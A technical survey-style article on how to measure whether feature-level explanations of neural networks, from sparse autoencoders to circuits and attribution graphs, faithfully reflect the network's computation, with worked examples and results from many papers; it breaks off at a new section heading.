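# Faithfulness of feature-level explanations of neural networks

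## Features, explanations and the criteria of faithfulness

A neural network takes an image, a sentence or the state of a game as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights set during training, then applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces the output, such as a score for each possible image class or a probability for each possible next word. Anyone who has the weights can print every intermediate number for any input, but there are millions of these numbers, and nobody can tell from the printout why the network classified a photograph as a cat or rejected a loan application.

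A feature-level explanation accounts for a network's output in terms of a few properties of the input, such as pointed ears in a photograph or a short credit history on a loan application. It is faithful to the degree that it matches how the network produces its outputs. This definition does not settle how to measure faithfulness. Researchers have proposed many measures, and two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

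### Activations, features and interventions

The numbers that a layer computes for one input are its activations. A layer with 500 activations places the input at a point in a 500-dimensional space, and a feature is usually a direction in that space. The further the point lies along the direction, the more strongly the feature is present. Individual neurons, which each compute one activation, make poor features because they rarely have one readable meaning. The usual explanation, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) summarise in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, is that a language model has more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap and each neuron contributes to many features.

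For a small language model called Pythia-70M, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, wrote each list of activations as

x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each v is the direction of one feature, its coefficient f is the feature's strength on this input (zero for nearly all features), b is a constant, and ε is whatever the features fail to capture. The directions came from a second network, a sparse autoencoder, trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few features from a large dictionary. The remainder ε accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance, so even the full set of features doesn't completely describe the activations.

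*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a feature's input side, the rule that determines its value on each input, from its output side, the effect of that value on the network's output. A neuron that recorded the gender of a sentence's subject but had no outgoing weights would have only an input side. Someone who observed only its activations would find a perfect gender detector, but would be wrong to include it in an explanation of what the network writes.

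To learn about the output side one has to intervene, that is, change a value inside the network on purpose and let the remaining layers run as usual. Marks and colleagues use the pair "The teacher" and "The teachers". Let m be the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". Run the network on the first phrase, overwrite one internal value a with the value a′ that it takes on the second, and record what happens to m:

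effect of a = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

The do(…) marks a value that the experimenter has set instead of letting the network compute it. An ablation is an intervention that removes a feature, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. An interchange intervention, as in the teacher example, takes the value from another input. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) note in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that this has the advantage of using only values that the network reaches on actual inputs. In a well-known case from Anthropic, which Šekrst and Geld retell, Lindsey and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and saw a feature for Texas become active before the answer "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

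Some networks choose actions instead of labels. The state of such an agent is its situation at one moment, and its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a numerical reward. The discounted value of a state is the expectation of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The features of an agent can be named properties of its state, such as "holds the key", and an explanation can also group states. The strictest such grouping is a bisimulation, in which states in the same group have the same rewards and the same probabilities of moving to each of the other groups.

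### Explanations and surrogates

An explanation is a sentence, a diagram or a list of features, whereas the output of a network is a set of numbers. To compare them one needs a rule that turns the explanation into a predicted output. That rule is the surrogate. Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, write E(x) for the explanation of what the network does with input x and s for the surrogate. With f for the network and d for some distance between outputs, their definition is

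Faith(E; d, s) = ∫ d( f(x), s(E(x)) ) dx, taken over all inputs x

Despite its name, the quantity is an error. Zero means the surrogate reproduces the network on every input, and larger values mean a less faithful explanation. For an image classifier, E(x) might record that a wheel is strongly present and a window weakly present, along with the importance of each for the class "car". The surrogate might then multiply each strength by its importance and add the products.

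The formula compares two sets of outputs. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this kind of agreement "fidelity" and reserves "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind a prediction. A very small network can show the difference.

An explanation can predict most of a network's outputs on the data and still misidentify the input that determines them. Suppose a network has two binary inputs, each of which is 1 in half of the data, and copies the first to its output. If the inputs agree in 95% of the data, the explanation "it copies the second input" correctly predicts 95% of the outputs. But it is wrong every time only one input is flipped, because it predicts that the output changes with the second input and not the first.

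Taken literally, Kumar and Ahuja's formula would reveal the mistake, because the false explanation is wrong on half of the four possible inputs if all four count equally. But nobody can do this for photographs, where nearly every possible array of pixels is noise. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a test set, so the result depends on the correlations in that set.

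Such correlations are common in real data. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) warns that a simple model fitted to imitate COMPAS, a risk score used in the US justice system, may rely on race even if COMPAS does not. Conversely, *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes how to build an explanation that omits a forbidden attribute, such as race, that the system does use. This is possible because a seemingly harmless feature such as zip code can stand in for race and still predict the system's outputs well.

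### Plausibility, and faithfulness as a matter of degree

*How do I fool you?* tested experts in law and criminal justice and found that misleading explanations with high fidelity could shift their trust in a system that did not deserve it. When six of them could explore various explanations of the same system interactively, only one trusted it, which is close to the baseline of 9.1%, though six people is a very small sample. The main result shows the kind of harm that Jacovi and Goldberg had in mind when they separated faithfulness from plausibility, the degree to which an explanation convinces a human reader. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the system's reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

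They advise evaluators not to measure faithfulness by how good an explanation looks to people, because anyone who understood the network well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Evaluators also should not use correct answers from human annotators, because when a network makes a mistake, the explanation should show what caused it. Better performance by users is not evidence of faithfulness either. They imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the system is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though none of the highlights would show how the system reached its answer.

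Fluent text makes the problem worse. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders, which turn an activation into a few English phrases. Training rewards a phrase when a second network can rebuild the activation from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a phrase only has to identify the activation to be rewarded. "Fires on words like 'sorry'" may be enough for that, and the explanation can then also include a claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news, whether or not that claim is true.

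Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. They reason that an explanation is an approximation and loses information, so it must depart from the network's reasoning on some inputs. A critic who searches for such an input will find one, and every method will therefore fail in turn. Jacovi and Goldberg saw roughly this pattern in the literature of the time. They propose that researchers ask how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

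Jacovi and Goldberg's conclusion seems right for large networks, but their argument doesn't rule out exact explanations, because an explanation can leave something out without getting anything wrong. Geiger and colleagues describe a toy network with four inputs, eight hidden units and one output, and a logic circuit that checks whether the first two inputs match, whether the last two match, and whether those two answers are the same. Nothing in the circuit corresponds to four of the hidden units, yet it gives the right answer on every input and after every intervention that has a counterpart in the circuit. So exact explanations exist, but Jacovi and Goldberg give good reason to expect that nobody will find one short enough to read for a large network with a tangled decision boundary.

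A single grade can also mislead. In the two-input example, the 5% of errors all occur when the inputs disagree, which is the only time it matters which input the network copies. Grading by region of inputs is therefore the more useful of the two proposals, provided that somebody knows which regions to look at.

### Agreement of outputs

Fidelity is the easiest criterion to measure, but the score depends on the inputs, on which part of the output counts, and on how much computation the surrogate may do. Kumar and Ahuja tested the last two on an image classifier. They started with an explanation that is exact by construction, the weights of the network's last layer, then replaced the importance of every feature with a random number. The surrogate still picked the same top class as the network on 97.5% of images, so checking the top class alone would not have revealed that the importances were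 meaningless. Over the whole output, however, the rank correlation between the surrogate's scores and the network's fell to 0.13, and the distance between the two probability distributions was 0.862 on a scale with a maximum of 1.

Their rules for a surrogate follow from results like this one. The surrogate should use every component of the explanation, or errors in the neglected component will go undetected. The comparison should cover all outputs. The surrogate should also be as simple as possible, because it represents the calculation a reader must do mentally to get from the explanation to the prediction. One earlier measure uses a surrogate with about a million trainable parameters, and in one version it reached 97.6% agreement on the top class for an entirely random explanation. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) restricts its surrogate for the same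 reason, since with a more flexible one the score would reflect the surrogate's capacity instead of the explanation's content.

A surrogate can also be too simple. Kumar and Ahuja can use a linear one because they explain only the final layer, which is linear. Features from an earlier layer reach the output through non-linear steps, so with a linear surrogate, a true explanation of them would get too low a fidelity score. The surrogate's complexity has to suit the layer, and fidelity scores are hard to interpret when that complexity is not reported.

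Even when two models make identical predictions, they may rely on different features. According to *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026), models with identical predictions give weight to different features in more than a third of cases. For one defendant whom two models both rate as high-risk, a model built from decision trees gives the most weight to prior convictions (38%), while a linear model gives the most to age (42%). These percentages come from attribution methods that can be wrong, so part of the disagreement may be measurement error. Still, much of the literature has relied on the premise, which Jacovi and Goldberg identify without endorsing, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The two-input example refutes this premise for any data where the inputs always agree.

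### Sufficiency and necessity

If an explanation names certain features as the reason for an output, one can keep only those features and see whether the output survives, or remove only those and see whether it collapses. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language systems that mark the words behind their decisions, turned these ideas into two scores. Let p be the probability that the system gives to the class it predicted, and R the set of marked words. Then

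sufficiency = p(whole text) − p(R alone)

comprehensiveness = p(whole text) − p(text without R)

A good explanation has a low score on the first and a high score on the second, which is a test of necessity.

These criteria depend on what it means to remove something. For the network that copies its first input, testing whether the second input is sufficient means keeping it and replacing the first. If the replacement value comes from a coin toss, the network's output matches the second input half the time, so the second input is plainly not sufficient. If the value comes from data points that share the same second input, which keeps the combination realistic, the output matches 95% of the time and the second input looks very nearly sufficient. Kumar and Ahuja warn with good reason against unrealistic replacements, on which a network may behave unpredictably, but realistic replacements preserve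 the correlation between the inputs. The test of necessity gets this case right with either replacement, since removing the second input never changes the output.

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can also contradict each other. Their example is a model that outputs 20 when its four binary inputs are all on. Switching off the inputs one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations assign different importances to the inputs, and the top two inputs in each are taken as the reason for the output. The paper compares the explanations on sufficiency, comprehensiveness and infidelity, which here is the average squared difference between each input's importance and the drop from switching that input off.

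| Importance of inputs 1 to 4 | Inputs named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best in one column, and the measurements are correct. The first explanation perfectly predicts the effect of every single change, but when only the two inputs it names are kept, the score is just 1. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the requirement that an explanation be "faithful" is incomplete until someone specifies what the explanation claims, which comparisons are relevant to that claim, and how to combine them into one score.

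Shanklin and colleagues think the use of the explanation should settle this. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send to applicants they refuse, stating the principal reasons. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. A common attribution method splits the joint effect equally, 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would take 4 off the score, more than correcting either problem named on the notice. The notice correctly reports shares of responsibility but doesn't help an applicant who wants to know what to repair or dispute. They do not conclude that the effect of single changes should decide the matter, because that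 rule also fails when either of two faults is enough to trigger a penalty, since repairing only one changes nothing.

The same tests apply to parts inside a network. Researchers call a set of internal parts and connections that they hold responsible for some behaviour a circuit. To test whether it is sufficient they ablate everything else. Marks and colleagues score the result as

( m(C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )

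where m is the measure of performance, C the circuit on its own, M the whole network, and ∅ the network with everything ablated. A score of 1 means that the circuit does as well as the network, and 0 that it does no better than nothing.

The choice of inputs can change this score greatly. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, gave a language model lists of objects in boxes and asked what a certain box contained. The circuit they found for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Across four tasks and three models, they compared 136 pairs of task variants. In 43 pairs each circuit also worked on the other variant, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. A high score over a mixed set of inputs also does not show that a single mechanism is at work. When they mixed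 box questions and addition problems in equal parts, they found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, although the circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. A claim about "how the model does the task" therefore needs a list of the prompts that make up the task.

Tests of necessity can also mislead. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which set the pattern for evaluating circuits, traces how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A few attention heads, components that carry information from one word to another, write the missing name. Knocking out all of these heads at once reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads that had been inactive or doing something else took over. A simple test of necessity would therefore have suggested that the heads that normally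 write the name were dispensable.

### Agreement under intervention

Geiger and colleagues treat explanation as the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. On that view the natural test is to make things different and compare. Write the explanation as a small algorithm with an inner variable, and pair that variable with some part of the network. Take two inputs, a base and a source. Run both the network and the algorithm on the base, but give the variable, and the part paired with it, the value from the source. The requirement is

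network(base, value from source) = algorithm(base, value from source)

for every pair of inputs. When it holds, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network: the two respond alike to matching interventions.

This criterion quickly rules out the explanation "it copies the second" if the experimenter chooses the interventions with some care. Flipping both inputs together changes the output, just as the false explanation predicts, so this intervention alone would not reveal the error. Another option is to replace only the second input with its value from a random data point. The false explanation then predicts the output correctly half the time, mostly because the replacement often has the same value as the original. Among the replacements that change the second input, it is right only 5% of the time, when the two inputs originally disagreed. The score for the same explanation of the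 same network therefore depends heavily on which replacements are counted.

Researchers must also specify where in the network to look for the variable. They often learn an alignment map, an invertible function that re-expresses the activations so that one coordinate represents the variable. They need to limit the map's flexibility for the same reason that they need to limit the surrogate's complexity. Even then, as Sutter and colleagues show, a match under intervention is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

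### Completeness and size

The backup heads in GPT-2 small raise the question of whether an explanation has left out something the network uses. *Interpretability in the Wild* poses it with a toy network that runs two identical circuits side by side and answers yes if either of them does. One circuit alone reproduces every output, so by fidelity or sufficiency an explanation that mentions only that one is perfect. The remedy is to damage the explanation and the network in the same way and see whether they suffer alike. For every set K of parts in the circuit C, the difference

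| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |

should be small, where F is average performance and M the whole network. In the toy case, let K be the circuit that the explanation found. The explanation is then left with nothing, while the network carries on with the other circuit.

The number of possible sets K grows exponentially with the size of the circuit, so a test can only sample them, and the claim must state how they were sampled. The circuit for GPT-2 small reached 87% of the model's performance. Random sets K and sets containing only one type of head produced only small differences. A greedy search for the worst case found sets that produced a difference of 3.09, compared with the intact model's performance of 3.56. Marks and colleagues use a check that takes less compute. They remove the circuit and score what remains, where the ideal score is 0.

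Two papers can both report high completeness but have measured different things. In *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a "completeness test" keeps the variables in the explanation and replaces the rest with values from a baseline distribution. Marks and colleagues call this kind of test "faithfulness".

A circuit that includes every component leaves nothing out but is too large to read. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes every circuit as a trade-off, since sparser circuits tend to score lower. Marks and colleagues could account for most of Pythia-70M's behaviour on subject-verb agreement with fewer than 100 nodes, most of them features, whereas about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. But some of those nodes were the remainders ε, each a vector with no interpretation, and Marks and colleagues say that these cannot fairly be compared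 with neurons. The circuit that they read through and annotated, for agreement across a relative clause, had 86 nodes and a score of 0.21. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that 79 attention heads keep about 60% of the model's margin on the task. Its final set of 189 heads does better than the intact model, which is also an imperfect match, because it means that the omitted heads were lowering the model's performance.

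An explanation's size is meaningful only once the unit is fixed, because heads, neurons and features are not interchangeable. A hundred features also need a hundred correct labels, and they may come from a dictionary 64 times as large as the layer's dimension, as in Marks and colleagues. Whoever will use the explanation should decide how much fidelity to give up for brevity. Kumar and Ahuja suggest plotting the error against the number of features and stopping where the curve flattens. This worked for two of the seven methods they tried. For the others, adding features brought little improvement, or the error went up and down.

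### Prediction by a reader

For explanations that are not computable, Jacovi and Goldberg describe a test called forward simulation, which they credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim. A person acts as the surrogate, predicting the network's output from the input and the explanation without seeing the network. The prediction is then compared with the network's actual output, so the test differs from asking whether the explanation is convincing.

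The result depends on who the readers are, what they could have predicted without help, and which inputs they see. Most people can guess how an accurate classifier will label a photograph of a cat, so the useful measure is how much better readers predict with an explanation than other readers do without one, preferably on inputs that the network gets wrong. The explanation must also not reveal the output. For example, "The network sees a cat here" would let every reader predict the output without explaining anything.

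On ordinary data, the test has the same weakness as fidelity. A reader who does not know that the network copies one of its inputs has to guess the output and is right about half the time. If the reader is falsely told that the network copies the second input, accuracy rises to 95%. But when only the second input is flipped, the same reader predicts the output correctly 5% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

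## Extracting features and assembling them into an explanation

A trained network does not come with a list of its features, so anyone who wants to explain it has to obtain one. An analyst can decide in advance which properties matter and search the activations for matching directions. The analyst can also use an algorithm to find directions from the activations alone, then try to interpret them.

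### Directions for concepts chosen in advance

The first approach follows the method in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017). To find a direction for "striped", the analyst collects photographs of striped things (in some experiments 30 were enough) and a set of random photographs, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the two sets by the network's activations at one layer. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept activation vector v is the vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to it and points toward the striped side.

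So far this shows only that the activations differ between striped things and random ones. To find out whether stripes matter for the class "zebra", Kim and colleagues measure how fast the zebra score h changes when the activations a of a photograph move a tiny distance δ along v:

S = lim ( h(a + δv) − h(a) ) / δ = ∇h(a) · v, as δ goes to 0

If the gradient ∇h(a) is (0.5, −1, 2) and v is (0.6, 0, 0.8), the sensitivity S is 0.3 + 1.6 = 1.9, so a step of 0.1 along v raises the score by about 0.19. The summary for the whole class is the share of zebra photographs for which S is positive. This share ignores the size of S, so a concept that raises every zebra score by a negligible amount gets the maximum value of 1. S also describes only the effect of tiny changes. If the score has levelled off, S can be close to zero even though removing the stripes altogether would change the answer.

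Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the classifier many times, typically 500, against different random photographs, and discard the concept unless its scores differ significantly from 0.5. This protects against noise, but the vector's label can still be misleading. When they used a vector trained on pictures of CEOs to sort photographs of stripes, the top three were pinstripes, so a network that is sensitive to this "CEO" direction may be responding to suits.

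Missing the concepts that nobody thought to label is a more serious problem. If a network recognises zebras by the dry grass behind them, a study using images labelled only for stripes, spots and hooves will not reveal this.

### Concepts found by clustering or factorisation

Clustering needs no labels. The analyst cuts photographs into patches, records the activations for each patch, and uses an algorithm to group patches with similar activations. If one group consists mostly of wheels, the analyst takes its average activation as the direction for "wheel". But each patch can belong to only one group, so a patch showing a wheel on wet asphalt can't be grouped under both "wheel" and "asphalt".

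Matrix factorisation removes that restriction. Write the activations of n patches as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices such that

A ≈ UV

Each of the r rows of V is a concept direction, and each row of U lists how strongly each concept is present in one patch. Clustering is the special case in which every row of U has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. A common alternative allows no negative entries, so concepts can add but never cancel.

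The analyst has to choose r, and a value that is too small merges concepts. Whatever the value of r, other factorizations fit the activations equally well with different concepts, because the matrices UM and M⁻¹V have the same product as U and V for any invertible matrix M. Banning negative entries excludes many of these alternatives, but not always all of them. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that the network uses these particular concepts.

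### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, such as those that Marks and colleagues used for Pythia-70M, also factorise activations. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list f of feature strengths, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation x̂:

f = ReLU( W_enc (x − b) + c )

x̂ = W_dec f + b

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, b and c are learned constants, and the columns of W_dec are the feature directions v₁, v₂ and so on. In the original version, training minimises

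‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + … )

The first term penalises reconstruction error and the second penalises feature activity. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) explains that without the second term the autoencoder could reproduce its input without disentangling anything. If λ is too large, the autoencoder discards information, and if λ is too small, too many features are active to interpret.

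The dictionary is larger than the layer because the network is thought to have more features than neurons. In a 500-dimensional space, 500 independent directions give exactly one way to write each x, usually with nearly every strength nonzero. If the dictionary has 8,000 directions, each x can be written in infinitely many ways, and the penalty favours one that uses only a few features.

Take a layer with three neurons, and a dictionary in which "blue" has the direction v₁ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and "square" has v₂ = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The constant b is zero. For the activation vector x = (3, 4, 2), the encoder gives "blue" a strength of 4, "square" a strength of 2, and everything else zero:

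4v₁ = (2.4, 3.2, 0)

2v₂ = (0, 1.2, 1.6)

x̂ = (2.4, 4.4, 1.6)

ε = x − x̂ = (0.6, −0.4, 0.4)

The remainder ε has a squared length of 0.68, against 29 for x, so the two features leave out 2.3% of x's squared length. Projecting x onto each direction separately would give strengths of 5 and 4. These are too high because the directions overlap, so the projections count the shared part twice. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.68 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.28. With λ = 1, the best strengths for these two features would fall to about 3.7 and 1.7, even though x is unchanged.

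This shrinkage is one reason why researchers replaced the original penalty. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, review the alternatives:

| Variant | How it keeps most features at zero | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on strengths | Every unit of strength adds to the loss | Shrinks the strengths of active features |
| JumpReLU | Each feature has a learned threshold | Hard to predict how many features will be active after training |
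| TopK | Keeps the k strongest features on every input | Simple and complicated inputs get the same number |
| BatchTopK | Shares one budget across a batch of inputs | Needs a separate threshold for use on single inputs |

Current work often combines one of these with Matryoshka training, in which the first few features must reconstruct the input by themselves, then a larger set that includes them, and so on up to the full dictionary. *CFM* (2026) uses Matryoshka training with BatchTopK to find 8,192 concepts that account for about 73% of the variance in 512-dimensional descriptions of image patches. *Mind the Tail* (2026) applies Matryoshka training to ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK autoencoders for another image model. For images, such autoencoders have replaced clustering and factorisation as the way to extract features.

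### Merged, split and absorbed features

The loss favours having few active features, which may not be the ones the network uses. Suppose the dictionary in the example also had a direction exactly along x, for "blue square". That feature alone, with a strength of 5.4, would reconstruct x perfectly and lower the loss from 1.28 to 0.54. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of example. Six features are enough to represent three colours and three shapes, but a large dictionary can have a feature for each of the nine combinations, so that only one is active at a time instead of two.

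Leask and colleagues found such combinations in practice by training a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. They also inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones, using GPT-2 autoencoders with 768 to 98,304 features. Some of the inserted features reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionaries had missed some information entirely. A larger dictionary therefore misses less information but contains more of these combinations, and they recommend trying several sizes for the task at hand.

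A general feature can also split into narrower ones as the dictionary grows. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) wrote twelve prompts that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say 'during'" feature covered only some of the prompts, so an explanation built from one prompt may name a feature that is inactive on another prompt with the same completion.

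Absorption is harder to notice. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that seemed to mean "starts with S" but did not activate on the word "short", even though the model could still spell the word. A separate feature for "short" was active, and ablating it had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablation no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the part of that feature's direction that pointed towards "starts with S", which showed that the feature for "short" had absorbed the information about the first letter.

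Since "short" always starts with S, the autoencoder can encode the word and its first letter in one direction, using one active feature instead of two with no loss of accuracy. Chanin and colleagues proved that this absorption lowers the loss in a simple case where one feature occurs only together with another, and they found it in all of the hundreds of language-model autoencoders they tested. For monitoring a model, a deception feature with unknown exceptions is worse than a noisy one because its failures are systematic. Matryoshka training counteracts absorption by making the early, general features work without the later ones. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that this training does not guarantee the same features in every run.

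Even the set of active features may not behave like a list of properties. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so adding "yellow" should leave the features for "shovel" active. Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, confirmed this behaviour on artificial data. But when they put up to five adjectives before nouns in prompts for Gemma 3 270M, the active features changed far more than the meaning did. The autoencoder may not be the cause, since the network itself may process a noun differently after an adjective.

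### Dictionaries that depend on the seed and the data

The dictionary an autoencoder learns depends on the random numbers its training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 131,000 features each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both closely matched those of a counterpart in the other dictionary. Only 30% of features were shared. Many of the others had clear, accurate descriptions, so a second run may not find a feature even if it is easy to interpret.

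*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) makes the result look less damaging. Across 96 autoencoders trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, the average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. The smaller dictionaries probably explain part of the gap, because Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap in smaller dictionaries. More importantly, the unstable features mattered little. Removing them did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones, a ratio chosen to offset how rarely unstable features are active. Unstable features tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation.

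Although the individual directions changed from run to run, together they spanned much the same subspace. One can then reasonably claim that something in this subspace influences the output, but singling out one direction would be arbitrary. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled the features from several runs and built a new dictionary from the most stable ones. After brief training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary dictionary.

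The training text also affects how many features two autoencoders share. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of autoencoders for Pythia 2.8B that differed only in their random seed. Each pair shared 29% of its features when trained on the model's own output, but 13% when trained on FLAN, a collection of instructions unlike the model's training data. In four of the five other models they tried, ordinary web text gave slightly more overlap than the model's own output, which they had hoped would be the best source in general.

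### From a layer's contents to its computation

An autoencoder shows which features a layer contains but not how the network computes one feature from another. Each layer of a language model has attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the activations at each word separately. Both add their output to a running total called the residual stream. Tracing a feature through an MLP quickly becomes intractable because the MLP's neurons are non-linear and each feature is spread over very many of them.

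Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda avoided this in 2024 with the transcoder. It has the same encoder and decoder as a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, so it can take the MLP's place. The crosscoders in *fmxcoders* (2026) are a related design. They reconstruct the activations of several layers from one shared set of features, but they still describe what the activations contain.

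Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature that reads from one layer can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer had produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version reduced to features in the first layer. The simpler graph is easier to read, but it may be wrong. The separate transcoders also showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, and if the model really does this, the simpler graph omits it.

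*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a small logical network whose workings are known, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a computation of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties encourage this, probably because an early feature, once active, can write to every later layer with little additional penalty.

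Zhuo and colleagues' method, from November 2026, allows each token (a word or part of one) a total of 360 active features across the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base, without fixing the number per layer. On average, 27.07% of the variance in the MLP outputs remained unexplained, compared with 27.64% when every layer had ten features and 32.17% for a JumpReLU version with more active features. With ten per layer, the unexplained share exceeded 40% in some middle layers, so an average can hide the layers where an explanation is weakest.

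### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Once there are transcoders for all the MLPs, Ameisen and colleagues proceed as follows.

1. Substitute the transcoders' output for that of every MLP and leave attention as it is. The result is the replacement model. Errors accumulate from layer to layer, and even the best replacement for an 18-layer test model chose the same next token on only half of the test prompts.
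2. Choose one prompt and run the original model on it. For every layer and token, compute the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoders' reconstruction, and add it back as a constant.
3. Freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on the others, and the factors that rescale the activations. This is the local replacement model, and on this prompt its output is identical to the original's.
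4. Draw a node for every active feature, every input token, every error and each likely output. Connect them with edges that show how much each node contributes to the next.
5. Remove the nodes and edges with little influence on the output. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour explained by 20%.

Because of the freezing, features influence each other linearly, apart from each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t is

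A(s → t) = a(s) · w(s → t)

where a(s) is the strength of the source and w(s → t) is what one unit of it adds to the input of the target along all the linear paths between them. The incoming edges add up exactly to the target's input before its threshold.

Suppose that the vector x = (3, 4, 2) from the earlier example is the output of an MLP, and that a feature in the next layer reads only its first coordinate. Of that feature's input of 3, "blue" contributes 2.4, "square" contributes nothing, and the error contributes 0.6. The error's squared length is only 2.3% of x's, but the error supplies 20% of this feature's input. A small reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that the explanation misses only a small part of a particular computation.

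Error nodes have no incoming edges and no interpretation, so when one of them matters, the graph can't show what caused it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a malware request with scrambled capitalization, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, and they could not trace why the model refused. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* also finds that errors account for a considerable share of the influence, especially on rare or complex prompts.

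One successful graph shows how the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each lead to features for saying the right letter in the right position, and these lead to "say DAG". "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through the attention patterns, which the method takes as given.

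This omission can remove the interesting part of an explanation. Given three options for the year World War II ended, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for tokens that follow "(B)" but doesn't show why the model preferred 1945. By default, the graph also leaves out features that are inactive because other features suppressed them.

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) released *CLT-Forge*, open software for the whole procedure. They trained a cross-layer transcoder for Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight processors, but their graphs still freeze attention. The exact match in step 3 is not evidence that a graph is faithful, because the added errors guarantee a match however poor the features are. Only interventions on the original model can show whether that model uses the mechanism the graph describes.

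### Whether features are the network's own units

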